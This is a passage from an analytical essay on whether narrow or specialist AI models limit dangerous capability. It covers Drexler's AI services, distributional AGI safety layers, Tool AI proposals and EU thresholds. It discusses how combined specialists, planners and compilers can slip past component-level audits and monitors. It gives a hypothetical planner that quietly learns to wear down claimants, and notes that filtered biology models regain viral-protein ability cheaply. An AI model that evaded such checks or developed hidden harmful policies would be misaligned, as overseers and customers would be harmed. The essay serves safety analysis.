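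The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student had started from the same weights. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small amount t. On any input, its outputs differ from the starting model's outputs by about Jt, where J is a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. One small training step towards matching those outputs changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJt. The dot product of this change with t is a positive multiple of |Jt|², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves either towards the teacher or sideways, even if the inputs are only lists of numbers. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J and the argument fails.

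A rule-based generator avoids this problem because a script has no weights or preferences. Program-as-Weights probably avoids it too, since its teacher is an OpenAI model and its student is a Qwen model. But the company could run into it when updating a specialist. If it trains a fresh copy of the same Qwen model on the old specialist's answers, it could pass on an undesirable habit even after removing every answer that shows it. Training the fresh copy on the script's answers would be safer.

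### Narrow models that are dangerous in their own field

Keeping other subjects out of a model doesn't help if its own subject is dangerous. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a model with strong abilities in biology or computer intrusion could contribute to a disaster while being mediocre at everything else. The opinion piece offers no measurements, but its argument is sound. Narrow programs such as KataGo, which plays Go, can far outperform people, and narrow training can also be used in dangerous fields. In 2022, researchers at a drug-discovery company reported that their software could also propose highly toxic molecules.

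Biology has many such narrow models. Protein language models learn from protein sequences much as other language models learn from text, and scientists use them to understand and design proteins. Maiwald and colleagues warn that someone could misuse specialised biological models to help design dangerous pathogens. These models are smaller than leading general models, which makes them easier to train, share and modify. Their developers usually let anyone download them.

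Some developers leave data about certain viruses out of training. To test this approach, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without data on viral proteins. The filtered models were worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins and almost unchanged on other proteins, and the difference grew with model size. However, retraining on the missing data restored the lost performance and cost less than $80 in chip time, even for the largest model.

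Most of the relevant protein data are public, so an attacker wouldn't face the shortage of text that O'Brien and colleagues rely on. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary. Their tests measured how well the models predict properties of viral proteins, not whether anyone could use the models to cause harm, and they point out that no established test connects the two.

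Making the training data even narrower wouldn't solve this problem, because a vaccine researcher needs a model trained on data about viruses. Such a model can't explain its results in plain language or plan laboratory work, so it probably helps trained biologists much more than beginners. Beginners may get more help if someone connects the model to others that can do those things.

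## Whether combined specialists amount to a general system

If one model can only read claim letters and another can only calculate payouts, a few lines of code can connect them so that together they settle a claim. As a company connects more specialists, the limits of each one become a poorer guide to the limits of the whole system. With enough specialists, the system might do nearly everything a general model does, and keeping each one narrow might no longer keep the system under control.

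### Drexler's AI services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, started from the systems developers build, which provide services such as translation. As developers automate more tasks, these services could eventually cover everything people do, at or above human level, without any single system doing it all. Drexler called this comprehensive AI services. He argued that studies of very advanced AI had mostly pictured a single mind-like agent pursuing a goal instead.

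Drexler describes a collection of AI services that includes services for developing new ones. He equates general intelligence with the ability to develop new capabilities, so the collection can be general even if each service is limited. When a customer needs something no existing service does, a development service builds it, guided by people's goals and by models of what people approve of.

Drexler gives several reasons why such a collection could stay controllable. Each service has a bounded task. Developers can restrict the information and resources a service receives, even if they can't interpret its inner workings. Services can compete with and check one another, and he considers collusion between them fragile and easy to disrupt. A system of many agents also need not act like one agent with one goal, just as a city of people with plans may have no overall plan. Finally, he sees little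 competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI.

Drexler's services perform narrow tasks but can have broad knowledge. He thinks a translation service can safely contain a great deal of information about the world, and that this improves its translations. By that standard, an adapter on a pretrained Qwen model qualifies as a bounded service, whatever else its weights contain. He relies on the surrounding system for control, whereas training a specialist from scratch controls what is in the model. The two methods can be combined, but his argument doesn't depend on training from scratch.

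He doesn't claim the collection would be safe. AI services could help malicious people or make dangerous agents easier to build, and he calls for more research on preventing agent-like behaviour from emerging in a collection.

### What a fixed set lacks

The insurance company's twenty specialists are predictable because fixed code controls when each one runs. The code sends each letter to the specialist that extracts the facts, passes the facts to the one that calculates the payout, and stops, so the system can't do a job its designers left out. The assistant that Deng and colleagues built from 28 specialists is more elaborate but has the same limit, because a programmer decided in advance which paths a question could take.

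Adding a planner, which chooses which specialists to run and in what order, would change this. Twenty specialists can form 20⁵, or 3.2 million, sequences of five. Most are useless, since a payout calculator can't use a department name, but a few may do jobs that nobody listed. For example, specialists that standardize addresses, extract dates and flag duplicate invoices could together help find groups of customers who coordinate false claims.

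Showing that every component is narrow places no firm limit on what an unrestricted arrangement of them can do. For example, engineers can build the logic of any digital computer from one kind of gate, which outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. But the computer's skill at a task comes from its program. Similarly, if a planner gets twenty office models to do a new job, the knowledge of how to do that job probably has to be in the planner.

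The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a similar objection after discussing the theory with Drexler. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a single agent. A service that coordinates others on arbitrary tasks would need broad knowledge of the world and would have to monitor plans over long periods. Training on short, bounded tasks suits a translation service much better than a coordinating one. If the coordinating service pursues a goal, it can use the harmless services as tools.

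Ngo expects Drexler to reply that the overseer could consist of bounded services. He doubts that this would work well enough, because many complex tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He doesn't see how one service for understanding ideas and another for writing essays could share that work. Developers might let the parts learn their own roles and ways of communicating, but then nobody could say what each part does. He notes that a definition of "service" loose enough to include such parts would also include each lobe of the human brain.

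Shared memory adds a further difficulty because it lets an activity continue from one request to the next. Suppose the insurance company gives its planner the full history of every claim and adjusts the planner each month to reduce total payouts. The planner may start requesting one more document whenever a claim is large, because some customers then give up. One specialist writes these requests politely and accurately, and another sorts the replies without mistakes. Both would pass every test in an audit, since neither contains a policy of wearing customers down.

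The planner might not represent that policy explicitly either. The policy could result from many small adjustments, each of which happened to lower payouts. The company would discover it only by examining the whole process, for example by comparing how often customers abandon large and small claims. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this general problem as a gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the system they form.

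### Specialists on demand

The compiler in Program-as-Weights turns a written description into an adapter in seconds. Each adapter does one job, but with the compiler, the system can attempt any task someone can describe in a few sentences, which is close to what people mean by a general model. An auditor who examines only the adapters in use will miss this and see a set of narrow models.

So far, this system is broad but weak because it uses a very small model for every task. Each adapter also turns one input into one output, so a long project would still need a planner. However, the same method with a much stronger base model could be just as broad and far more capable.

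The simplest control is to separate making specialists from using them. The insurance company could compile its twenty adapters, test them and then disconnect the compiler. The running system would again be a fixed set of adapters, and the company would reconnect the compiler only when a task changed.

If employees need new specialists often, someone could approve each description before the model is compiled. But if a review takes five minutes and compilation takes two seconds, the review causes almost all of the wait, and managers will be tempted to drop it. A reviewer may also miss the purpose of a request. A dishonest employee could ask for one model that identifies letters from elderly customers, another that imitates a garage's style of writing, and a third that makes messages sound urgent. Each has innocent uses, so a reviewer could recognize the fraud only by seeing how the three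 are connected.

The most important restriction is probably to stop other software from requesting specialists. A planner that can write its own descriptions of the specialists it wants can fill any gap it finds in its abilities. Testers then have no fixed list of tasks to check, and auditing specialists one by one loses most of its advantages. An ordinary access permission is enough to enforce this restriction, as long as the planner can't obtain a person's password or persuade an employee to submit the request.

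When a general model acts as the teacher and writes the training examples, as in compile by training, its provider could add another check by refusing harmful requests. This check fails if the user switches to a teacher without such safeguards.

### General intelligence as a network

A general system could appear without anyone designing it, according to Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025). In *Distributional AGI Safety*, they define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any task people routinely do. They propose that it might first arise as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, in which no single agent is an AGI.

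One example is a group of agents producing a financial report. A coordinating agent divides up the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse trends. The coordinator then combines the results. General ability could grow gradually as a network gains skills, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinator. A network might not need a coordinator if its agents can find one another and buy services directly. Common communication standards, such as the Model Context Protocol from the AI company Anthropic, make this easier. People could also supply missing skills, for instance by doing physical jobs for a network that sets its own objectives.

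The hypothesis is plausible but less directly relevant to narrow specialists. Today's agents usually run on general models, any of which could attempt the whole financial report with suitable tools. A network of such agents starts with far more general ability than twenty models trained on invoices and letters.

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection:

- Market design sets the rules under which agents deal with one another. Agents would work in a controlled environment with restricted access to the internet, under identities tied to legal owners. They might have to deposit money that they lose if they cause harm.
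- Baseline safety covers each agent separately, including its resistance to attack and a reliable way to shut it down.
- Monitoring looks for sudden jumps in what groups of agents can do, and for stable clusters that exchange large amounts of information. Some alarm thresholds would stay secret so that agents can't learn to remain just below them.
- Regulation covers liability, insurance, international standards and limits on how much computing power or influence one group can acquire.

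Several of these measures apply directly to specialists created on demand. Software would track how quickly an existing agent generates new ones, and would quarantine the agent and restrict its resources if it exceeded a set rate. Firewalls would separate groups of agents, so that an agent that runs code couldn't directly call one with access to private data. The insurance company could adopt small versions of both by limiting new adapters to, say, five a week and putting a monitored gateway between its customer records and its payment system.

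The layers work best if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each one misses a tenth of dangerous events. If the misses are independent, only one event in 10,000 gets past all four layers. If every layer misses the same tenth, four layers are no better than one. Agents built on one base model may share its weaknesses, and so may monitoring software that uses the same model. Tomašev and colleagues mention using copies of a single model as an advantage, since copies may be less likely to work at cross-purposes, but that similarity could also make the copies fail together.

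Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because its interactions are visible from outside, unlike a single model's reasoning. This seems right when one organisation runs the network and records every message. It is much less certain on the open internet, where nobody can require all agents to join. The proposal also needs central infrastructure for identities and alarms, and they warn that powerful people, or the network itself, could take control of that infrastructure. They acknowledge that many of their measures still need development, and present no experiments.

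### Tools without the dangerous combination

The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants governments to prevent AGI from being built. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes the danger as a combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. A system with only one or two of these properties can still be extremely useful. The Go program KataGo, for example, is autonomous and highly skilled but not general. Aguirre uses the term "Tool AI" for systems that lack at least one of the three properties, and he thinks they could transform medicine, science and education.

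Aguirre proposes caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, enforced partly through security features in the chips. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, meaning that an injured person wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Developers of more limited systems would have a safe harbour from this liability, which would give developers a commercial reason to keep their systems limited.

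He also expects people to combine tools into larger systems under human oversight. However, the three properties can come from different components of such a system. Strong specialists supply intelligence, a compiler supplies generality, and a planner that acts without approval supplies autonomy. Liability rules should therefore apply to the assembled system as well as to each model. A cap on training might miss a large collection of small models, but a cap on running them could still cover them if it counted their combined use.

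A more basic objection is that some useful tasks may require general thinking. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses a suggestion that a highly persuasive AI could convince politicians to ban dangerous AI development. Such an AI would only have to talk, but persuading wary people would require it to predict their reactions in detail, and the abilities it used for this could serve many other purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to training an AI to drive red cars and expecting it to be unable to drive blue ones.

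They also discuss an AI that only outputs mathematical proofs for a program to check. It might be safe, but they know of no proof that would stop another developer from building a dangerous AI. They think people who make proposals like this tend to assume a narrow system when discussing safety and a nearly unrestricted one when discussing benefits. They point out that the chess computer Deep Blue had little economic effect, while ChatGPT made people expect a great deal of change, and they attribute the difference to generality.

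The objection is strong for persuasion, and probably for running a company or directing research. It is weaker as a general rule, since AlphaFold made a major contribution to biology without being general. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly ask whether narrow AI could prevent a catastrophe, which is a much higher standard than usefulness. The insurance company doesn't need a superhuman summary of a phone call, but their warning would apply if it wanted a specialist that could persuade any customer to accept a lower settlement.

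### The pull towards one model

Even if tools are safer, companies may prefer agents. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that human approval becomes a bottleneck as AI improves. If a person takes up half the time of each trading decision, even instantaneous software would at most double the overall speed. Human judgement may also stop improving the decisions. In computer-assisted chess, players at first improved on the program's choices, but from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games.

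Gwern adds that agents should become more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, when to search for information and how long to work on a problem. When acting doesn't help, it can answer questions as a tool would, so with enough training it should never do worse. This argument is about performance and doesn't account for the harm that mistakes could cause. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

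Preferring agents doesn't necessarily mean preferring one model, since an agent can call many specialists. Ngo suggests that services that need similar abilities may work more efficiently as one system, because people use mostly the same mental abilities for different tasks. A system that learns new tasks quickly also avoids repeated retraining. Events since 2019 have mostly supported him. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after Drexler's report, criticises it for neglecting foundation models, the large pretrained models that developers now adapt to many tasks. The essayist had understood the report to mean that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, a commenter went further and saw a trend towards one huge system that acts as a unit.

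Single models have since become much better at long tasks. Tomašev and colleagues supported their hypothesis partly by noting that most models could complete software tasks only if they would take a person less than three hours. In May 2026, the research group METR listed Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This weakens one reason to divide work among agents, but not the argument from cost. Tomašev and colleagues expect businesses to keep choosing cheaper, specialised models that are good enough for the task.

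A specialist saves more than it costs only on very frequent tasks, so a typical company will probably use a general model to plan the work and handle unusual requests, and specialists for the routine parts. This saves money but provides little capability control, because the general model can still do everything it could before.

### How EU guidelines treat narrow models

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models, including documenting how they trained the model and publishing a summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10²², as the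 law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025).

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech meets both conditions, but the European Commission doesn't consider it general-purpose because it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks. Models trained with as much computing power to play chess or predict the weather are also outside the definition. A model below the threshold can, in exceptional cases, count as general-purpose if it is competent at a wide range of tasks. Above a separate threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings further duties such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents.

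Specialists trained from scratch are clearly outside the definition. The Tiny Recursive Model's training on ARC puzzles took at most about 10²¹ operations, a hundredth of the 10²³ threshold, and the model produces only coloured grids. Specialists adapted from pretrained models are closer to the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so pretraining a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens takes about 6.5 × 10²² operations. Pretraining the same model on 28 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold.

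Adding an adapter would still not give the insurance company the duties of a provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Training an adapter on 4,800 examples of 500 tokens takes roughly 10¹⁶ operations, less than a millionth of the computation used in pretraining. The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the Act is interpreted.

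The test fits collections less well because it applies to one model at a time. A thousand specialists trained with 10²¹ operations each would use 10²⁴ in total, ten times the threshold, but none would reach it alone. The test also fits a compiler poorly, since a compiler outputs weights instead of text, images or video. The Commission could use its exception for unusually versatile models, but it would first have to decide whether being able to make a specialist for almost any task is the same as being able to do those tasks.
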